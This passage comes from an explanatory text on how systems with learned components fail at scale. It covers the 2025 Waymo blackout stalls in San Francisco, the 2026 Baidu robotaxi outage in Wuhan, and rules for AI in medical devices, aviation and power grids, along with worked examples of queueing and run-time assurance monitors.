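Training data are just as hard to divide. In the video example, if 1 percent of users have the new version, long videos make up 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.2 percent of the pooled data, so the new version runs on models trained almost entirely on data from the old one. Users may like its recommendations during the trial but dislike them after the full release, when those recommendations have changed the training data. We can't estimate this effect by scaling up a measurement from the small group, as we can with the number of calls.

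### Matching the method to the question

| Method | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one component | Has this part improved by this measure? | Every part that uses its output |
| Test of the whole chain after retraining | Do the known parts still work together? | Real load, users' reactions and undeclared consumers |
| Simulator | Which designs and settings deserve a real test? | Any influence that its builders did not include |
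| Live trial with two groups | How does the new version affect individual users? | Effects through shared servers and data |
| Staged rollout | Does the new version crash, and how much work does each user cause? | Effects that need a large share of users or a long time |

Forecasts have worked best for quantities that engineers could measure directly and check soon afterwards. Fugu's neural network only predicts how long a chunk of video will take to arrive, and Puffer can measure the actual time seconds later. An ordinary planning program uses the prediction to choose how to stream the video. The February 2019 version of the network still performed nearly as well as the retrained one years later.

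Huang and Liu predicted how much load a language-model server could handle without its cache much more accurately than they predicted when a healthy server would collapse. The formal models of retry storms likewise identify dangerous settings better than they predict how long an outage will last.

Even a long record of success covers only the conditions that have occurred. Yan and colleagues could not rule out that something new, such as a user on an unfamiliar kind of network, would make Fugu fail badly before they could retrain it.

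## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together: San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026

By December 2025, the driverless cars of Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered more than 100 million miles. They had coped with small power cuts but never a very large one. On 20 December, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at the same time at junctions and in traffic lanes. Just over three months later, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu also stopped at the same time on the roads of Wuhan.

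### How a rare request became a backlog

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop: it halts, then crosses when its turn comes. Sometimes the driving software sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff give advice but do not take control. The car waits for an answer, which usually comes soon.

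Waymo set up this check as a precaution early in its deployment. The check worked during smaller outages, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but the company was still adapting it to the fleet's current size. By then Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five regions, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail.

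Waymo has not said how many remote staff it had available that day, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 operators each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. They can keep up with 500 requests an hour, but if 1,000 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 400 an hour, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 20 minutes.

Fleet growth alone is enough to cause this change. Suppose each moving car meets ten dark lights an hour and sends a request at one in four of them. If the operators can answer 600 requests an hour, they can keep up with 200 moving cars, which send about 500, but not with 400, which send 1,000. Waiting cars send no further requests, so the backlog levels off when 240 cars are still moving, because these send 600 requests an hour.

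| Cars in the blackout (invented example) | Moving | Waiting for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 185 | about 15 |
| 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 800 | 240 | 560 |

A company that tested the check with 200 cars would have seen nothing wrong. With 800 cars following the same rule, 70 percent of the fleet would be standing still.

The backlog built up late in the day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that some lights failed as early as noon but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. The filing does not explain why the surge came then.

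Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes an exchange between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie texted her that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana replied that all the places Lurie had reported were clear, and that her staff had cleared them before 7 p.m. without telling him.

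### Waymo's figures and the city's

City officials questioned Waymo at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) published a summary that differs from Waymo's account mainly in emphasis.

| | Waymo | City |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | More than 7,000 dark signals crossed | Over 1,500 robotaxis stalled |
| Cars retrieved by hand | Under 4 percent of long stops | At least 63 |
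| Emergency services | First responders moved two cars | At least three cars hindered responders, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking crews on their way to two fires |
| Main explanation | A surge in requests on streets that the outage had already congested | Slow and unreliable responses from Waymo |

The city's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is probably a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., but only 829 of its cars drove there in that period, an average of almost two stops per car. The retrieval figures are consistent with this, since 63 is just under 4 percent of 1,593.

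Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals crossed does not show that long delays were rare. If every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been about one for every four or five signals crossed. Waymo points out that some of the long stops had nothing to do with dark signals, so the true rate was lower, by an unknown amount. It also points out that some of the cars its staff retrieved were parked out of the way. However, Waymo counts a stop as resolved if the car eventually drove on by itself, even if it had blocked a junction for half an hour.

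The total length of the stops is unknown. Each lasted at least two minutes, so together they lasted at least 53 hours, but the total could be much higher. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. In January it had at first treated the number of stops as confidential too.

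The city has good evidence for its complaint about slow responses. According to The Voice of San Francisco, emergency management head Mary Ellen Carroll said her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and had once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for remote assistance. Carroll objected that the city's crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" service for the company. Waymo apologised and agreed that too much of the work of moving its cars fell to first responders.

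### How stopped cars hold up other cars

A car waiting for an answer also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed this in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that operators may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their software treats each car as independent.

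Suppose three Waymos are waiting in line at a traffic light that has lost power, and all three have sent requests. If operators answer the rear car first, then the middle one and then the front one, the first two answers don't let any car move, because the front car still blocks the others. If each answer takes two minutes, no car can move for six minutes, whereas the front car could have left after two if operators had answered it first. Meanwhile, the queue may reach back to the previous junction and trap more cars there. Servers in a retry storm similarly waste capacity when they process requests whose answers no longer help anyone.

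Smith suggests that poor handling of the request queue could have made delays longer than the shortage of operators alone would have, but he calls this speculation. Waymo's figures do not show how many cars were stuck behind other Waymos. They also cannot show whether the jams would have outlasted the blackout, as in a metastable failure, because the lights were still dark when Waymo suspended its service.

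The learned component seems to have played a small part. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause was apparently an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. Waymo has not said whether a trained model or a hand-written rule decides when a car sends a request. In either case, the company had chosen to make the car wait and not provided enough staff for a blackout of this size.

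### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at about 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so as many as nine in ten may have kept running.

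Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. The doors opened, though some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a journey that normally takes 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. He told Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

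The cause is still not publicly known. Police called it a "system failure" in a preliminary finding that did not identify what failed. Before any investigation had finished, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the outage, states as fact that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with these systems, but it names no source.

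A city transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In September, Baidu had still not explained the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article on the service's return to Wuhan. We therefore cannot tell whether a learned component contributed or this was an ordinary software fault, or whether a test could have revealed the problem beforehand.

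### When stopping is no longer safe

When a single car has a problem, stopping is usually sensible. At city speeds, its passengers are in much less danger once it stops, and other drivers can go around it. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has campaigned for four years for a minimum standard for this condition, because a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not can create a new hazard. He argues that a car that does this while waiting for help may not deserve to be classed as fully able to drive without human intervention.

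The hazard grows faster than the number of stopped cars, because all of them depend on the same roads and the same people. Ten cars stopped on different streets cause ten small delays, but a hundred in one district can block the streets that recovery crews need. In San Francisco the surge occupied the remote operators and slowed the hotline firefighters could use to report a blocked road, so the backup for stuck cars failed at the same time as the cars got stuck.

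Statistics about individual cars can hide this risk. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If the cars stop independently, about one stops each hour, and the chance that ten or more stop in the same hour is about one in nine million. Now suppose the cars stop only when a shared fault halts all of them, which happens once every 1,000 hours on average. The average is still one stop per hour, so a regulator who looked only at that rate could not tell the two fleets apart, even though the second would leave 1,000 cars standing in the road at once about every six weeks.

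The type of failure that occurred in San Francisco was foreseeable. City officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars blocking traffic before Waymo received permission in August 2023 to run a commercial service, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended emergency plans for automated transport. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had also called for plans that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants and cars that obstruct roads.

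Waymo could probably have estimated the overload too. Earlier outages would have shown how often a car sent a request at a dark traffic light, and the company knew the size of its fleet and how many requests its staff could answer. Predicting which junctions would jam, or when, would have been much harder.

### Repairs and new rules

Waymo told the state regulator that it had made two changes by the end of January 2026. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals surge; in December, almost an hour passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company said it had also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

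In the invented example, halving the requests would let 400 cars keep moving, because they would send only 500 an hour. If the fleet grew to 800 cars, they would again send 1,000 an hour and the backlog would return. Fewer checks also mean cars cross more dark junctions relying on the software alone, which is the risk the checks were meant to reduce. Waymo's filing gives no results from a drill or a later blackout, so it is hard to say how well the changes would work.

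Waymo also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator to address in the new rules it is writing. Koopman and others disagree. He told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake if it responded poorly to a blackout. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. As of May, the United States had no federal law on the safety of driverless cars, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

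A similar problem occurred around San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, when Waymos stood in heavy traffic for so long that some ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with a flat battery lengthens the jam, so the cars behind it use more charge. Lurie then asked the state for standards on how driverless cars should operate during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*).

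China took broader action in April, when it stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to unnamed people quoted in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star. Companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities, but Baidu's rivals continued their existing services. Reuters could not immediately confirm the suspension, and the ministries did not comment. China resumed issuing permits in July, after an industry-wide safety review. For a few months, such a freeze keeps fleets from outgrowing their support staff. But nobody has published the cause of the Wuhan outage, so engineers at other companies cannot check their own cars for the same fault.

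A draft national standard, completed in June, deals with the fallback more directly. It would require a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. The rule would cover both the dark junctions in San Francisco and a loss of contact, if that is what happened in Wuhan. It would be hard to meet, since companies use remote help for the situations in which they least trust the car to operate on its own.

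Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August, but users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. That month it updated its notice to riders to list network failures, communication failures and power cuts among the known risks they accept when they book. This may affect who pays for a future outage, but it does not help other people on a blocked road. Chinese legislators also began to consider a draft road safety law that month, which would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic offences committed while a car drives itself.

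In California, the toughest restriction on Waymo that year concerned a different fault, which was failing to stop when necessary. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a closed construction zone and another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A general instruction to be more decisive would therefore not make a fleet safe. Waymo had already tried to correct similar behaviour in May.

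A week later, several Waymos got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco during a storm and caused traffic jams. The company again paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A pause prevents new trips, but someone still has to clear the cars that are already stuck.

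## Learned components in medical devices, aircraft and power grids: rules and safeguards

A safety-critical service is one whose failure can directly cause injury, death or the loss of an essential supply. Robotaxi fleets are a recent example, but engineers and regulators have worked on older ones, such as nuclear plants and airliners, for decades. They still disagree about whether the most complex ones can be safe.

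### Normal accidents and high reliability

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in the blog essay *High reliability organizations* (2019). He blamed two properties of such plants. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways the operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next with little spare time or capacity in between.

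In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the results normal accidents because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of his book, calls this the more pessimistic view, since it implies that a major accident is almost inevitable in some settings.

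Perrow argues that better management cannot solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central authority and strict obedience to procedures, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, because nobody has written a procedure for the situation they face (Soule, 2020).

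Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous work with few serious accidents reply that some organisations manage both. Their staff follow strict procedures on ordinary days, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. The researchers call these high-reliability organisations. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US energy laboratory, applies their habits to power-grid control rooms. These habits include deference to expertise, a reluctance to simplify and close attention to how the system is running.

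This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it depends on the kind of practice a carrier's crew gets by landing aircraft every day. Nobody can rehearse a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. A good safety record does not prove that a system is safe, either. Suppose each plant of some kind has a one in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year. A person who works at one for 40 years has a 99.6 percent chance of never seeing an accident, and will reasonably think the plant is well run. Yet 400 such plants will have a major accident once every 25 years on average.

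The 2019 essay notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson examines the same kind of accident as Perrow but is more optimistic. Some of the failures described earlier give grounds for optimism, because tight coupling is partly a design choice. Engineers can loosen the coupling between clients and a server by limiting retries or open agent sessions. Perrow's theory gives no accident rate that anyone could check, so it is more useful for showing engineers where to look than for forecasting accidents.

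Learned components add to a system's complexity, because nobody can list everything a trained model might do, and they may act faster than people can follow. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions" among the possible effects of using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the guidance. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. High-reliability organisations depend on those skills in an emergency.

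### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

A company that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This suits a device that changes every few years, but not a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, described in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

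The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* explains that the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

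The FDA accepted change control plans before it wrote this guidance. Its 2021 action plan for medical software describes a program that uses AI to guide a person taking ultrasound images of the heart. The agency authorised the program in February 2020, and the manufacturer used a change control plan to cover later modifications.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has a plan for updating a program that flags brain scans for possible stroke. The plan allows the company to retrain the program every six months on scans from more hospitals. It may release a new version if, in a set of 2,000 test scans, the program finds at least 92 percent of strokes and wrongly flags at most 10 percent of the scans without one. The company could release a version that scores 94 and 9 percent at once, but would need a new application for one that also looks for tumours.

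The main strength of this arrangement is that the company commits to a test before it knows the result, so it cannot pick a more favourable test afterwards or talk itself into a release as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. One weakness is that if the same 2,000 scans decide every release, the company will gradually select versions that happen to suit those scans.

A plan also covers only one product. Suppose a hospital ward has monitors from four manufacturers, and each manufacturer's monitors produce 6 alarms an hour. The nurses can answer 30 alarms an hour on average, so by the queueing formula in the background section the mean time to deal with an alarm, including the wait, is 1/(30 − 24) of an hour, or 10 minutes. Each manufacturer's plan allows an update that detects more emergencies but also produces 20 percent more alarms. After one update, the mean time rises to 12.5 minutes. After all four,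 the ward has 28.8 alarms an hour and the mean time is 50 minutes. Each update has passed its own test, and no manufacturer has the information to predict the delay.

### Aircraft: models that stop learning

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, which are not yet binding. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the rules cover systems trained on data that assist people or work with them. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. It planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular fields of aviation.

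EASA's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, covered only models frozen before approval, so it excluded components that keep learning in service. The second issue, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is the basis for the current rulemaking, according to the agency's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

Freezing a model stops it from changing in flight, so the engineers' tests remain evidence about the version in use. A manufacturer could still collect data from flights, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the result. The American approach to medical devices is more permissive, because regulators can approve a plan that covers later versions before they exist.

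A frozen model's own decisions cannot retrain it unnoticed, but it may perform worse as conditions, such as air traffic, change after training. Freezing also means that every aircraft in a fleet has the same model, so a situation that causes errors in one will cause errors in all of them. If each aircraft learned separately, their faults would differ, but testing one would reveal little about the others.

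### The EU AI Act: safety components and feedback loops

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

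The amendment also redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

This wording fits a broken part better than a harmful interaction. Suppose an emergency call centre used the database from the background section, which a slightly worse cache policy slowed twentyfold. The policy's purpose is performance, and a slight decline in its own performance is hard to call a malfunction. Metastable failures between correctly working components raise the same difficulty.

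Article 15 of the Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. This covers loops through data, like the one between police patrols and crime records, but not loops through load, such as retry storms, or loops between a model that has stopped learning and the people who react to it. The same article has a broader requirement that high-risk systems be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, but it sets no test for this. It suggests backup plans as one method.

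The Act treats changes much as the FDA does. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Changes a system makes through learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

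Under both schemes, a change in the product or its purpose triggers a new review, but even a large change in its surroundings may not. Suppose a company sells 1,000 units of a grid controller and, five years later, a million. Each unit is the same, but together they can now shift the grid's supply or demand. The EU's transitional rule has a similar gap. If the first unit of a type went on sale before the new duties apply, the manufacturer can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone, even when an update would make them safer.

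The EU Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to addressing networked systems in a recital on monitoring products after they go on sale. It says that a provider's monitoring should, where relevant, include an analysis of interaction with other AI systems, including other devices and software. This could alert someone to the four alarm systems on the hospital ward, but only after patients had started to wait.

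These duties largely do not apply to aircraft. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission makes aviation rules for AI safety components. The amendment moved machinery to a similar arrangement, with its own health and safety requirements due by 2 August 2028.

### Guidance for American power and water systems

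The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, but it gives more practical detail than the European law. It advises operators to consider first whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. They should then test the system on separate equipment, next with real hardware that is not in production, and only then in live operation. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

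Human oversight is a safeguard only when people have time to think. San Francisco's blackout showed that remote staff can become the bottleneck, and the agencies note that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. Its work on AI so far consists of studies and advice. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, a NERC white paper on machine learning in real-time operations connects interest in AI with the grid's growing complexity. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy, concentrates on AI's potential benefits for reliability. In a March talk, Texas RE (2026), which oversees the standards in Texas, presented AI as applied statistics that supports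 human decisions.

That description may become less accurate as utilities use more AI. In September, New York regulators who had audited the utilities' use of AI warned that a "growing dependency" posed risks, according to Utility Dive (2026). An operator who accepts almost all of a model's recommendations is still formally in charge, but may struggle to notice when one is wrong.

### Run-time assurance

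Run-time assurance lets engineers use a learned controller that they cannot fully verify. They add a simple backup controller that they can verify, and a monitor that switches control between the two. When the learned controller proposes an action, the monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe if that action went ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately, before the system reaches a safety limit, and keeps control until there is a comfortable margin again.

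Suppose a drone inspects power lines near an airport and must not cross the airport's boundary. A learned controller flies it. The backup can do only one thing, which is to brake and hover. The monitor checks the drone every half second, and the backup needs another half second to take control. If the monitor lets the learned controller continue now, a full second may therefore pass before the drone starts to brake. In the worst case, the learned controller spends that second accelerating towards the boundary. The distance needed is

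v × t + a × t² / 2 + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b)

where v is the speed, t the delay, a the greatest possible acceleration and b the backup's braking rate. The first two terms are the distance covered during the delay, and the last is the distance needed to stop. With a speed of 20 metres a second, a delay of one second, acceleration of 2 and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the sum is 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 metres.

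If the boundary is 90 metres away, the monitor lets the learned controller continue. Half a second later the drone is 80 metres away at the same speed, so the monitor switches to the backup. The drone travels up to 10 metres more before braking starts and then needs at most 55 metres to stop, so it stops about 15 metres short of the boundary, however badly the learned controller behaves. A cruder monitor that allowed only for braking from the current speed would not switch until the boundary was 50 metres away, and the drone might cross it by about 30 metres.

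The guarantee is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and several concern the monitor:

- It must measure position and speed accurately, or add its largest possible error to the margin. If it shares a faulty sensor with the learned controller, both will be wrong together.
- It must run on time, even when the drone's computer is overloaded.
- It must check every limit that matters. A monitor that knows only about the boundary will not prevent a collision with another drone.

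The backup has to work from any state in which the monitor might hand over control. If a strong tailwind reduces its braking from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the worst-case distance rises from 81.5 to about 102 metres, and the old margin is too small. The state the backup leads to must also remain safe. A hovering drone eventually runs out of battery, and a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane replaces one hazard with another.

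CISA similarly recommends that operators of industrial plants set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, and that they be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation. Its example is a model whose outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. In a fast process, a safeguard that waits for poor outputs may act too late, whereas the drone's monitor acts on what could happen next.

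The method works best where engineers can express danger as a measurable limit, such as a distance, pressure or temperature, as they can in much of aviation and the power grid. It helps little with the stroke program, because no simple verified rule can determine whether a scan shows a stroke. The fallback there is a doctor, who takes longer and also makes mistakes.

### Safe units in an unsafe network

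Run-time assurance can itself cause trouble when many units use it. European power grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Suppose 200,000 homes have batteries that each supply 5 kilowatts to the grid on a winter evening, or 1,000 megawatts in total. A learned controller decides when each battery charges and discharges, and a monitor protects the equipment by disconnecting the battery if the frequency drops below 49.8 hertz.

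Now an 800-megawatt power station fails. The grid has 1,500 megawatts in reserve, which is more than enough, but the frequency dips below 49.8 hertz before the reserve takes full effect. All the batteries then disconnect at once, leaving the grid 1,800 megawatts short. The reserve cannot cover this, so the frequency continues to fall.

In a test of one battery, the battery would disconnect correctly and the grid would lose 5 kilowatts. A trial with 2,000 batteries would add only 10 megawatts to the shortfall, which the reserve would easily cover. The danger begins at 140,000 batteries, when the extra loss reaches 700 megawatts. Tests on small groups can reveal this danger only if somebody adds up the losses across all the batteries, and a battery maker with a tenth of the market may never do so.

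The disconnection rule in this example is hand-written, but the learned controllers add to the risk by making the batteries act alike. If the controllers have all learned from the same electricity prices, they will discharge their batteries at the same hour, so the potential loss of power is largest when the grid most needs that power. A simple remedy is to spread the batteries' thresholds over a range of frequencies, so that most stay connected while the reserve takes effect. This has to be a rule for the network, because a different threshold doesn't make any single battery work better.

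Most of the rules in this section stop at the single product or plant:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | Final guidance, in use | One device and its planned changes |
| EASA's AI proposal | Not yet binding | An AI system and its use in aviation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | One system before sale, then its interactions where relevant |
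| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | An AI system and the plant around it |
| NERC's planning standard | Binding | The grid as a whole, in simulation |

The last entry, NERC's transmission planning standard TPL-001, is an older rule that does not concern AI. It requires planners to simulate the loss of a line, a generator or other equipment, and to correct the plan if the rest of the grid could not handle the loss. It is the only rule here that requires a test of a whole network, and it exists because power engineers learned long ago that sound equipment can fail together.

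A planner could use the same kind of study to find the battery problem, but only if the model included the batteries and their thresholds. The simulators described earlier failed because they lacked such details. Learned controllers are harder to model than generators because a manufacturer may keep their behaviour secret and change it with the next update. Regulators could help by requiring manufacturers to report how their units respond to shared signals, such as frequency and price, and to report again after each retraining. Planners would not need to know how the controllers work internally.

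### The cost of leaving learned components out

A ban on learned components in essential services would avoid some of these problems, but it would not remove the risk that Perrow described. Three Mile Island had no learned components, and the sustaining effects in the survey of metastable failures did not involve any either. Hand-written rules can also perform worse than systems with learned components. In the Puffer trial, the simplest hand-written rule did worse than Fugu, which is partly learned.

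The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, makes a similar case in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which argues that machine learning produces more accurate forecasts and helps operators decide faster at critical moments. ERCOT wants to use these methods, so the paper is better evidence of where they might help than of how much they would help.

Delaying a good update also harms patients, which a regulator will overlook if it counts only the harm from bad updates. In the stroke example, suppose the current version finds 92 percent of strokes and a new one finds 94 percent. If the hospitals using it see 5,000 strokes a year, then during a six-month wait for approval they will miss about 50 strokes that the new version would have found.

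A forecast that is more accurate on average can be less accurate on the days that matter most. Suppose that demand on a grid is 50,000 megawatts and the usual forecast is typically wrong by 3 percent, or 1,500 megawatts. A learned forecast is typically wrong by 2 percent, or 1,000 megawatts, so on most days the operator could keep 500 megawatts less in reserve. But in a rare winter storm, unlike anything in the training data, the learned forecast might be 12 percent too low and the usual one only 8 percent. An operator who relied on the learned forecast alone would then underestimate demand by 2,000 megawatts more than with the usual one, at a time when a power cut is most dangerous.

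The operator can run both the learned forecast and the older one, and use the learned one while they roughly agree. When they differ by more than a set amount, it can prepare for the higher demand. This keeps most of the savings on ordinary days, but the operator holds more reserve than it needs when the learned forecast was lower and turns out to be right. The utility also has to keep maintaining the old method, and keep staff who understand it, for years in which it will rarely seem necessary.
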